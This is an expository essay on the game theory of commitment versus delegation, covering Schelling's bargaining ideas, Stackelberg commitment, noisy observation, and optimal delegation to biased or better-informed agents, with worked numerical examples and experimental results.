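# Commitment versus delegation: when a principal should bind itself and when it should let a more competent agent act

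## What it means to commit and what it means to delegate

Game theory studies situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. In such situations, a player can gain an advantage before play begins by committing or delegating. A player commits by fixing a course of action in advance, announcing it and making it irreversible, and delegates by handing the decision to someone who knows more or bargains better. The two conflict because a skilled agent needs freedom to use that skill, and a commitment takes that freedom away.

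A woman selling her house will accept anything above some minimum. Her only potential buyer values the house at between 0 and 100 above that minimum, but she does not know the exact amount and considers every amount equally likely. Suppose she names a price of 50 above the minimum and refuses to discuss any other. If the buyer believes the price is final, he buys whenever his value is at least 50 above the minimum. That happens half the time, so she gains 0.5 × 50 = 25 on average. This is the best fixed price, because at a price p above the minimum the house sells with probability (100 − p)/100, giving an average gain of p(100 − p)/100, which is largest at p = 50.

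Now suppose she hires a broker who can see the buyer's value and haggles for a share of it. The value is 50 on average. A broker who wins half of it earns the seller 0.5 × 50 = 25, exactly what the fixed price earned. One who wins 60 percent earns her 30, and one who wins 40 percent earns her 20. (These sums leave out the broker's fee.)

The choice therefore depends on how well the broker bargains, and the seller does better with the broker only if the broker wins more than half of the gain from a sale. A broker who knows exactly what the house is worth to the buyer but bargains badly earns less than a seller who doesn't know this and sets a firm price. The firm price loses every buyer who values the house at less than 50. The broker can sell to these buyers too, because some price always suits both sides, but gives up part of the gain on every sale.

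The fixed price, however, works only if the buyer believes the seller will keep to it. He may suspect that she will lower it if he refuses. If she took a refusal to mean that his value is below 50, her best second price would be 25. A buyer with a value of 60 who foresees this gains 10 by accepting now and 35 by waiting. If he loses nothing by waiting, he waits, as does every other buyer with a value above 50, so nobody buys at 50.

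### The terms

The seller here is the principal, whose interests are at stake and who chooses between committing and delegating. The broker is the agent, to whom the principal hands the decision. The buyer is the opponent, who reacts to what he sees the seller or broker do, or expects them to do. The word "opponent" doesn't imply hostility, since buyer and seller both gain from a sale and are opposed only over the price.

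Competence means the agent's advantage over the principal in information, calculation or bargaining skill. The good broker is better both at seeing how much the buyer values the purchase and at winning a large share of that value. Discretion is the agent's freedom to act on its own judgment when the decision arises.

A commitment is a choice made in advance that its maker cannot later revise, even when revising it would be to the maker's advantage. For example, a seller who has committed to a price above 40 must turn away a buyer who values the good at 40, although the seller would gladly accept 30. A commitment or any other announcement is credible if the opponent believes it because he can see that its maker will or must follow through.

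A player's best reply is the strategy that serves that player best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes it as a complete prediction. If everyone expected these strategies, no player acting alone would have a reason to depart from them.

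An equilibrium in this sense can still rest on an empty threat. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which a proposer makes a low or a high offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 5 and she gets 1. If she accepts the high offer, the proposer gets 1 and she gets 5. If she rejects either offer, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the proposer offers low and the responder accepts. In another, the responder's strategy is to reject a low offer, and the proposer, expecting this, offers high. Each strategy in this second equilibrium is a best reply to the other. But if the proposer did offer low, the responder would accept, because 1 is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers low. If the responder could commit in advance to rejecting a low offer,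 she would get 5 instead of 1.

### Why fewer choices can be worth more

The general argument comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The chapter containing this line had appeared as an article four years earlier. Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

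*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal. At any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. The facts of the case therefore do not settle the price. One side eventually concedes because it thinks the other will not. A bargainer who has visibly lost the ability to concede settles which side that will be. Intelligence and skill in debate do not always help and can even hurt, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as someone who really is.

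Schelling's own example is also a house sale, seen from the buyer's side. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Just saying he will go no higher achieves little. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he can truthfully say he won't pay it. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have the same effect. In the book, Schelling generalized this by defining commitment as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs so that it becomes self-interested to follow the announced course.

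The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't get out of it. If the seller never learns of it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet may also be reversible. As Schelling pointed out, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The seller may also commit. If she first makes a binding demand for $19,000, the buyer can only accept or refuse. If the two bargain by letter and their binding offers cross in the post, no sale takes place, although both wanted one.

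Real commitments also come in degrees. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a model on Schelling's view that a bargainer is committed to the extent that conceding is costly, and lets the players' own demands determine how committed they are. Most of the argument, though, needs only the simple case in which a player either can or cannot back out.

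The game of Chicken is a stark example of commitment. Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, describes two very fast cars starting towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each expected to keep the wheels of one side on the white line. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. Each driver's best reply is to swerve if the other will keep straight on, and to keep straight on if the other will swerve. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other keeps straight on, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. Now suppose one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window, a tactic that an article in the New Statesman lists among the game's temptations. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver, having seen him do it, does best to swerve.

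By giving up his steering wheel, the first driver leaves the other with what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash. This works only if the other driver is watching and can still steer. Driving skill doesn't help the first driver make this commitment, and it can hurt him if he keeps his wheel. If his opponent knows he is good enough to swerve safely at the last moment, the opponent has a reason to keep going straight.

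### What Schelling wanted agents for

Schelling valued agents mainly as a way to bind the principal. His 1956 essay describes two ways to do this. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the opponent see this. A buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in a stronger bargaining position than the board itself would be. Second, the principal can use an agent with interests of its own. An insurance company's threat to sue over a collision is more convincing than the motorist's own threat, because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

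A worked example in the later book shows how far the second use can go. The opponent first chooses left or right, and the principal sees that choice before choosing up or down. Each cell of the table lists the payoffs to the principal, the opponent, and a bystander who could serve as agent, in that order.

| Answer | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | principal 5, opponent 3, agent 2 | principal 0, opponent 2, agent 1 |
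| Down | principal 0, opponent 4, agent 1 | principal 1, opponent 5, agent 0 |

If the principal moves for herself, she answers left with up and right with down. The opponent foresees this and goes right, which gives him 5 instead of 3 and leaves her with 1. If she irrevocably hands her move to the bystander, who prefers up whatever the opponent does, the opponent gets 3 from left and only 2 from right. He therefore goes left, and the principal gets 5. Even if she has to pay the bystander's 2 herself, she keeps 3, which is more than the 1 she gets without delegating.

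This agent has no competence in the sense defined above. He knows nothing that the principal does not, and if the opponent did go right, he would answer wrongly from her point of view. He is valuable only because he is ready to do so. The broker in the house sale, by contrast, is valuable for judging each buyer correctly and acting on that judgement. Both arrangements are called delegation, so it is easy to credit one with the advantages of the other.

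Schelling observed that an agent's freedom can be a handicap. In his example, if the executive branch of the United States government is free to negotiate the best arrangement it can, it may be unable to hold any position, because its partners believe it would concede rather than break off the talks. If the same negotiators are bound by a law that Congress cannot amend in time, their position is firm because the other side can see that they have less discretion, even though they are as able as before.

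### Three options

A principal who faces an opponent can therefore do one of the following.

The principal can commit herself, as in the house sale, where the opponent believes she will hold to a price of 50. She chooses her commitment by anticipating how the opponent will reply to it. How much she gains depends on the game, and in some games she gains nothing.

The principal can delegate with full discretion, as with the broker who sees the buyer's value and agrees to whatever price seems best on the day. Because there is no announcement to respond to, the opponent responds to what he expects the agent to do, knowing that the agent will do whatever looks best at the time.

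She can also delegate under binding instructions. A broker with visible, irrevocable orders to sell at 50 or not at all gets the seller the same 25 as the fixed price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats such an agent as a device that commits the player to a strategy, and Schelling remarked that agents with complete instructions for every contingency are only messengers. Looser orders, such as a minimum price with freedom to ask for more, leave the agent some room to use its competence. The strategic advantage depends on whether the orders bind. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, point out that if principal and agent can rewrite their contract without friction once the opponent has moved, the agent does what the principal would have done anyway, and the advantage is lost.

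The conflict between committing and delegating is sharpest when the principal can commit and the agent cannot. The choice is easier in other cases. If the broker could see the buyer's value and make a final demand that the buyer believed, the broker would always ask for slightly less than that value. The seller would then earn close to 50 on average and have no reason to keep the decision. If neither the seller nor the broker could commit to a price, the seller could not count on earning 25 herself, so she would gain from using any broker who bargained better than she did.

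The hard case also arises in practice. A developer selling a hundred houses at list price can point to the other ninety-nine when a buyer asks for a discount, and Schelling noted that the advantage goes to the party with other negotiations to protect. But a broker hired for skill at fitting the price to the buyer cannot very convincingly promise to keep it fixed. The developer forgoes that skill if she keeps the pricing decision, and she gives up her influence over what the buyer expects if she hands the decision over with full discretion.

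## What an announced commitment gains, and when it gains nothing

A firm price helps the seller by changing what the buyer expects and therefore what he does. The size of such an advantage is easiest to work out in a small game from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), in which the principal chooses Up or Down and the opponent chooses Left or Right.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
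|---|---|---|
| Principal plays Up | principal 2, opponent 1 | principal 4, opponent 0 |
| Principal plays Down | principal 1, opponent 0 | principal 3, opponent 1 |

Up gives the principal 1 more than Down whatever the opponent does, so without a commitment she plays Up. The opponent foresees this and plays Left, and the principal gets 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the principal commits to an action before the opponent chooses, and he sees her do it. Game theorists call her a leader, or Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can gain by fixing its output before its rival does. If she commits to Down, the opponent's best reply is Right, and she gets 3. Down is the worse action for her whether he plays Left or Right, but committing to it changes which one he plays.

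She can do better still by committing to a mix, in which a random draw chooses her action with probabilities she has announced. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If she plays Up with probability p, Left gives him p on average and Right gives him 1 − p, so he plays Right as long as p is below one half. Her average payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises with p. At p = 0.5 the opponent is indifferent, and she gets 3.5 on average if he plays Right. To avoid relying on that, she can choose p = 0.49, which makes Right strictly better for him and still gives her 3.49. Above one half he switches to Left and she gets 1 + p, which is never more than 2.

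*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* describes the standard method for finding the best commitment, which this calculation follows. For each of the opponent's actions, the leader finds her best mix among those to which that action is a best reply, then chooses the mix that gives her the highest payoff. Here she can get at most 3.5 if the opponent plays Right and 2 if he plays Left. Part of her gain from mixing comes at the opponent's expense. He gets 1 both in the Nash equilibrium and when she commits to Down, but averages only 0.5 against the even mix.

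Suppose the principal instead lets an agent choose the move freely. The agent may calculate far better than she does, and may even see the opponent's action before choosing. It still plays Up, which earns her 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. The opponent can predict this if he knows that the agent is competent and serves the principal, so he plays Left and she gets 2. If the agent were known to decide by tossing a fair coin, the opponent would play Right and she would get 3.5 on average.

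A promise to play a mix is hard to keep, because whenever the draw comes out Down, the principal would gain 1 by playing Up instead. An opponent who sees her act only once cannot tell a broken promise from an honest draw. In security games, a defender guards targets against an attacker. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual justification for assuming mixed commitments in these games, which is that the attacker can watch the defender many times before acting and so learn how often she takes each action. The paper also considers an attacker who can observe some aspects of her behaviour but not others.

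### Whether the power to commit can hurt

Commitment does not hurt the leader in a two-player game if she may commit to any mixed strategy and her opponent sees the commitment and always gives a best reply. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader's payoffs are then, as a set, at least as high as her Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

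A leader who can commit does at least as well as in her favourite Nash equilibrium, mainly because she can commit to the strategy she would have played there. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best reply to hers, so he can do no better than to play it, and she gets her equilibrium payoff. She can also choose a different commitment if it would give her more.

The words "as a set" are needed because of ties. The leader can usually break a tie by shifting her mix slightly, as with 0.49 above, but in some games no shift helps. Suppose the opponent gets 1 whatever happens, while the leader gets 5 when he plays Left and 0 when he plays Right. Her payoff may then be anything from 0 to 5, with or without a commitment. The theorem compares these ranges of possible payoffs and does not guarantee that she gets the highest payoff in her range.

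Von Stengel and Zamir's result also covers correlated equilibria. In these, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player can gain by disobeying. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easy proof by linear programming, but the idea can be explained without it. When the mediator recommends Left to the opponent, he can infer how likely each of the leader's actions is, and Left is a best reply to that mix. The same is true of Right. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average of her payoffs from these mixes when the opponent replies as recommended, so she gets at least as much by committing to the best of them.

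Commitment can help a leader either by selecting the equilibrium she prefers or by securing an outcome outside every equilibrium, which delegation cannot do. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, apart from games with certain ties, whenever the best commitment is a single action, that action and the opponent's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the leader could earn more by mixing in a little of some action that does better against that reply, without changing the reply. In Chicken, the driver who throws away his steering wheel selects the equilibrium he prefers, but a driver with full discretion would get the same result if his opponent happened to expect him to keep straight on. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the principal's payoff of 3.5 lies outside every equilibrium, so an agent who remains free to choose cannot reach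 it, whatever the opponent believes about the agent's nerve or skill.

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The leader's payoff also depends on which commitments she can make. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who can commit only to staying within certain subsets of her possible actions. If those subsets divide the whole range into consecutive intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get from simultaneous play and from full leadership. With other collections of subsets, she can get less than her lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

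### Zero-sum games

Commitment gains nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, even if the leader may announce any mix of actions. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The principal wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and pays him 1 if they differ. Without commitment, the only equilibrium has both players mixing evenly, and she averages 0. If she announces the even mix, she still averages 0, whatever he does. If she announces heads with probability 0.6, he shows tails every time and she averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If she commits to heads, she loses 1 every time.

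The general reason is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let v be the highest average payoff the principal can secure when her opponent knows her mix and chooses the reply that harms her most. Let w be the lowest average payoff to which he can hold her when she knows his mix and chooses her best reply. The theorem is that v equals w. In simultaneous play, she can use a mix that secures at least v and he can use one that holds her to at most w, so she gets v. She also gets v as a leader, because she announces her mix and faces the most harmful reply, as in the definition of v.

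A commitment helps the principal when it leads the opponent to choose a reply that the principal also prefers. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, once the principal has committed to Down, both players prefer Right to Left. Players in a zero-sum game never share such a preference, because the opponent's best reply is always the worst one for the principal.

Committing to a single action does no harm in a zero-sum game if that action is an optimal strategy by itself. Otherwise it gives the opponent information the principal should have kept. She can safely reveal her rule for randomizing, but not the action it selects. If she plays heads and tails with equal probability in matching pennies, but the opponent glimpses her coin and reads it correctly 60 percent of the time, he wins 60 percent of the rounds and her average payoff is back at −0.2.

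In a zero-sum game, a principal loses nothing by using an agent that can't bind itself, and it gains from whatever competence the agent brings. A player in a simplified poker game, for example, gains nothing by announcing how often he will bluff. But few of the conflicts in which people want to commit are zero-sum. A buyer and a seller both lose if the house goes unsold, and carrying out a threat usually harms both sides.

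### When the opponent cannot see clearly

A leader's advantage also depends on the opponent seeing the commitment. Bagwell (1995) argued, in *Commitment and observability in games*, that even a small error in what the opponent sees can remove the advantage. Suppose that in Conitzer and Sandholm's game the principal irrevocably picks Up or Down, and the opponent receives a report of her choice that is correct 99 times in 100. They cannot settle on Down and Right. If the opponent is sure that she plays Down, he must treat any report of Up as an error, so he plays Right whatever the report. But then she does better to play Up and get 4. The opponent can see this too, so he cannot expect Down. Only Up and Left remain, and she gets 2, the same as if she could not commit.

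The argument does not depend on the size of the error, and it would hold even if only one report in a million were wrong. Bagwell's general result is that if the opponent always has a single best reply, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes are the same with slightly noisy observation as with simultaneous moves.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random play. His game always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies, that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. With 1 percent noise in the game above, the principal plays Down 99 percent of the time and Up 1 percent. A report of Up is as likely to be true as false, because the principal plays Up as often as the report is wrong. The opponent is therefore indifferent between his replies to that report, and in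 equilibrium he answers it with Left about 51 percent of the time, which is just often enough to remove the principal's gain from playing Up. She gets 2.99 on average, compared with 3 under perfect observation. With 10 percent noise she gets about 2.88.

The dispute is therefore about which equilibrium to expect. The noisy game has three: Bagwell's, the one just described, and another mixed one close to Up and Left. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one that favours the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for any number of players and again leaving aside special payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that backward reasoning allows under perfect observation is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when there is a little noise. These theoretical results don't establish how people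 actually play.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The leaders' payoffs were those in the table above multiplied by 1.60 German marks. The opponents' payoffs differed from those in the table but led to the same best replies, so the labels Up, Down, Left and Right still apply. There were three groups of 40, and half of each group were leaders. In one group, the opponents saw the leader's actual choice. In the other two, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the false one on the outside, depending on which numbered chip was drawn from an urn of 100. The chance of a false report was 1 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other. The opponent wrote his reply on the sealed envelope and could open it only afterwards. Everyone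 played five rounds and never played the same person twice. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with a 10 percent chance of a false report.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing Down in the first round | Leaders choosing Down in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

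Leaders facing noise drifted away from Up, the opposite of what Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. They did so because their opponents mostly took the report at face value. In the noisy sessions, opponents read "Down" 212 times and answered with Left only 16 times. Leaders learned that the report influenced their opponents and used it. Oddly, fewer leaders committed by the end with no noise than with 1 percent noise. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, thought that the students with perfect information had understood the game after two rounds and began to vary their choices out of boredom. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

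The word "experienced" matters here because, with 10 percent noise, most leaders began with Up, and half of the pairs in the five-round group played Up and Left in the first round. A principal who meets an unfamiliar opponent once is in a position more like the first round than the last. The game also gave each player only two actions, and Huck and Müller expected that with more actions, play might settle between the two predictions.

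### Why an opponent would look

Bagwell's argument assumes an opponent so sure of what the leader has done that he would ignore evidence to the contrary. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that such opponents exist, because people outside a model are always a little unsure of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs. An unsure opponent benefits from seeing what the leader did, so the leader may still gain from committing.

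Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also examine an opponent who either sees the principal's move correctly or knows that he hasn't seen it, while she knows only the chance of each. This weakens commitment less than a report that may be false. Suppose that in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the opponent sees her move with probability q, and when he doesn't see it, he expects Down and plays Right. The principal gets 3 from Down. If she switches to Up, she gets 2 when he sees it and 4 when he doesn't, for an average of 4 − 2q. Down is therefore at least as good for her whenever q is one half or more, and no random play is needed. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, where two firms set quantities, the leader gets its full advantage once the chance of being seen reaches three quarters, but up to two thirds there is an equilibrium in which it gets none.

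*An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) tests the case where the opponent must pay to see the principal's move. The theory resembles Bagwell's. An opponent who can work out what the principal has done will not pay to see it, however low the price. Once she knows that he won't look, her move cannot influence his. Random play can again restore the value of commitment. Suppose that looking costs the opponent 0.01 in the game above. If the principal plays Up 1 percent of the time, looking saves him 0.01 on average, which equals the cost. If he then looks half the time, and plays Right when he hasn't looked, she gets an average of 3 from either move, the full value of a commitment to Down.

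This rescue fails in some games. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as lobbying, in which each side chooses how much to spend and the opponent can pay to see the leader's outlay. Whatever a player expects the other to spend, only one level of spending is best, so the leader never has a reason to randomize. The opponent can work out the outlay without looking and so never pays to see it, which means that any positive cost of looking removes the advantage of moving first. If the opponent can instead pay to see the result, the advantage survives in full when the cost is small. A long jumper who sees how far his rival has jumped learns something he could not have worked out, because the distance depends on luck as well as effort.

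Commitment may still have value in contests if the opponent can choose how much to pay for a more precise observation of the leader's move. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, showed that such contests have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, small observation costs also remove the leader's advantage in standard models of firms competing on price or quantity, but allowing for players who are not perfectly rational restores it. A simpler practical remedy is for the leader to bear the cost of displaying the commitment, as a developer does by publishing a price list, so that the opponent pays nothing to observe it.

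## What a more competent agent gains, and what it can cost

Unlike a commitment, which has value because an opponent responds to it, an agent's knowledge can have value without an opponent. Its value is easiest to measure in that case. The principal must then decide how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, credit Holmström (1980) with first defining this delegation problem.

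Suppose the owner of a firm must decide how much to invest in a new shop. The best amount for her, in millions, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her loss is the square of the gap between what the firm invests and the best amount. A local manager knows the best amount, but he likes running a big shop and always wants to invest b more than is best for her. She cannot change this preference by paying him.

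If the owner decides without the manager, she does best to invest 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she gives him full discretion, he always invests b more than is best for her, and she loses b². With b = 0.2, that loss is 0.040, less than half her loss from deciding without him. Full discretion is better for her as long as b is below about 0.29.

She does better still if she lets the manager choose any amount up to a cap of 1 − b, which is 0.8 here. When the best amount is below 0.6, he still invests 0.2 too much. When it is higher, he would like to invest more than 0.8, but the cap holds him to 0.8. That is 0.1 too much if the best amount is 0.7, exactly right if it is 0.8, and 0.2 too little if it is 1. The cap does not restrict him with probability 1 − 2b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to her average loss. With probability 2b it does, and the error is spread evenly from b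 too much to b too little, so its average square is b²/3. Her total average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029.

The cap should be 0.8 because, if the manager wants more than that, the best amount lies between 0.6 and 1, and the middle of that range is 0.8.

### Asking for advice

The owner could also keep the decision and ask the manager what he knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegating. Advice from a biased agent loses information because the agent has reason to exaggerate. If the owner believed every report, a manager who saw that 0.5 was best for her would report 0.7. She would learn to subtract 0.2, he would then exaggerate more, and she could not keep believing any exact report.

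A vague report can be credible. With b = 0.2, suppose the manager says "low" when the best amount is below 0.1 and "high" otherwise. The owner invests the middle of each range, 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high". A manager who sees exactly 0.1 would like 0.3, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which he says. Below 0.1 he prefers the smaller investment and above it the larger one, so he has no reason to lie. But "high" covers nine tenths of the possibilities, and the owner's average loss is 0.061. No finer set of messages is credible at this bias, and if b is 0.25 or more, the owner can't learn anything from the manager's messages.

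| Manager's bias b | Owner decides uninformed | Owner takes advice, at best | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In this example, giving the manager full discretion beats asking for his advice whenever the advice carries any information. With two messages the owner's expected loss is b² + 1/48, compared with b² under full discretion, and with more messages it is still above b². Dessein concludes more generally that delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. The comparison assumes that the owner does not change the manager's choice. If he expected her to correct it, his choice would serve only as advice.

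People can also waste unbiased advice. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a language model that traded better than people did in simulations. In one game the model advised players on which move to make, in another it commented on the player's own plan, and in a third players could delegate the move to it. Only access to the delegate seemed to raise the groups' gains, by 0.084 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain. Groups without AI averaged 0.537. Recommendations added 0.006, and players who received them often changed or ignored them and went back to cautious swaps that looked even. Even so, 44 percent liked the adviser best and 19 percent the delegate.

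This evidence is weak because the p-value for the delegate's effect rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once. The model also took about ten seconds of a one-minute turn to answer, which left players less time to consider its advice.

### When the principal cannot say what is likely

The cap of 0.8 depends on every amount being equally likely. An owner entering an unfamiliar market may have no idea which amounts are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that gives such an owner the smallest worst-case loss.

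If the rule has to be fixed, the owner should give the manager full discretion over the range from 0 to 1 when b is at most one half, and otherwise invest 0.5 regardless. No compromise between the two lowers her worst loss, because any fixed rule that responds to the manager's knowledge gives her a loss of at least b² in some state. With b = 0.2, her worst loss under full discretion is 0.04. It is the same under the cap of 0.8, since the investment is never more than 0.2 too high or too low. An owner who finds the even spread plausible can therefore keep the cap without adding to her worst loss.

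The owner can lower her worst expected loss by randomizing. At b = 0.5, full discretion and a fixed investment of 0.5 both have a worst loss of 0.25. Suppose instead that with probability one third she invests 0.25, and with probability two thirds she lets the manager choose any amount from 0.5 to 1. If the best amount is 0, her loss is 0.0625 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so her expected loss is 0.1875. If the best amount is 1, the losses are 0.5625 and 0, and her expected loss is again 0.1875. It is no higher for any amount in between.

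The best random rule that He and colleagues found always allows one low default amount and always forbids a range just above it. Sometimes it also allows an interval above the forbidden range, with limits that the owner draws at random. For b = 0.5, the default is about 0.41, the forbidden range ends at 0.59, and the worst loss is 0.17. The forbidden range keeps the manager at the default when little investment is needed. Even if the best amount is 0, he would like to invest 0.5, so he would choose any allowed amount that is closer to 0.5 than the default is.

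The same rule remains best if the owner knows only an upper limit on the manager's bias. But the lottery helps little when the bias is small. At b = 0.2 it lowers her worst loss from 0.040 to 0.039, a small gain for a procedure that the manager would find hard to understand and she would find hard to keep to.

### When to trust an agent's judgement

The manager in this model sees the best amount exactly. Most agents have only opinions about it, so a principal has to ask whether those opinions are good enough, even when the agent shares her goals.

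Dorst and colleagues (2021) found that a principal should let an agent take every decision she might face if and only if she totally trusts the agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) restates this result. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any value t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t.

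An overconfident agent shows why no weaker condition is enough. Suppose that if the owner learned that the manager expected a shop to earn at least 100, she would expect it to earn only 80. Then she should not let him decide whether to open a shop that costs 100. He would open it whenever he expected it to earn at least 100, and she would lose 20 on average each time.

Deferring to the agent on every decision requires still more if its aims may also differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal must then come to share the agent's preferences between any two actions once she learns what it believes and wants. The manager with b = 0.2 fails this test because he prefers to invest 0.7 when 0.5 is best for the owner. But she still does better by delegating this decision than by making it uninformed, so the test is far too strict for deciding whether to delegate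 one kind of decision.

Their own example of a looser standard is a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent's probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, but she believes these are much too close to 0.5, and that it always rains when the agent's probability is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4. A bet wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. At x = 0.5, she expects to gain nothing on average by using her own judgement, but she expects the agent to bet only when it will rain, which earns her 0.25 on average. At x = 0.9, the agent always declines. She would disagree if she knew its probability was 0.6, but deciding alone she would also decline. Delegating is never worse for her, for any x.

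An agent may also be worth hiring because it has options the principal lacks. In another of their examples, principal and agent have the same beliefs and aims, and both open any box that is worth opening on average. The principal's three boxes have average values of 2, 0 and −1.67, so she earns 0.67 per box. The agent can also open two more, with average values of 2.5 and 5, so it earns 1.9 per box. She should hire it even if it keeps up to 1.2 per box. A broker is useful in the same way when he knows buyers the seller would never meet.

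### How a better-informed agent can do harm

With squared losses and full discretion, the principal always gains when her agent learns more, because the agent overshoots by the same amount, b, however much it knows. But when the choice is between two actions, Xu (2024) shows in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that better information for a biased agent can make delegation worse for the principal.

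Xu's motivating example is a child-protection office whose social workers see an algorithm's risk score and decide whether to investigate. Suppose the office assigns a loss of 3 to an investigation and a loss of 10 to missing a real case. It therefore wants to investigate whenever the probability of a real case is above 0.3. The social worker, who has to do the work, investigates only above 0.5. The score gives a probability of 0.6, which he then combines with his own information.

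| Probability after the worker adds his own information | What he does | Average cost to the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or 0.65 | always investigates | 3 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | investigates only at 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | investigates only at 0.9 | 2.25 |

A worker who knows little does what the office wants because nothing he learns could change his mind. One who knows somewhat more sometimes reaches 0.4, where he drops a case that the office would have pursued. The worker who knows most drops only cases that the office would also drop. Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only when the agent always does what the principal would have done with the same information. In this model, a more biased agent is never better for the principal.

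A principal who is allowed to keep the decision avoids this harm, because in the middle case she would order the investigation herself and pay 3. But she has to know how much the agent knows and how biased it is, as Xu's model assumes she does. She also loses this protection if a rule requires her to delegate. Xu's example is the European Union's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which the model treats as a duty always to leave the final decision to a person.

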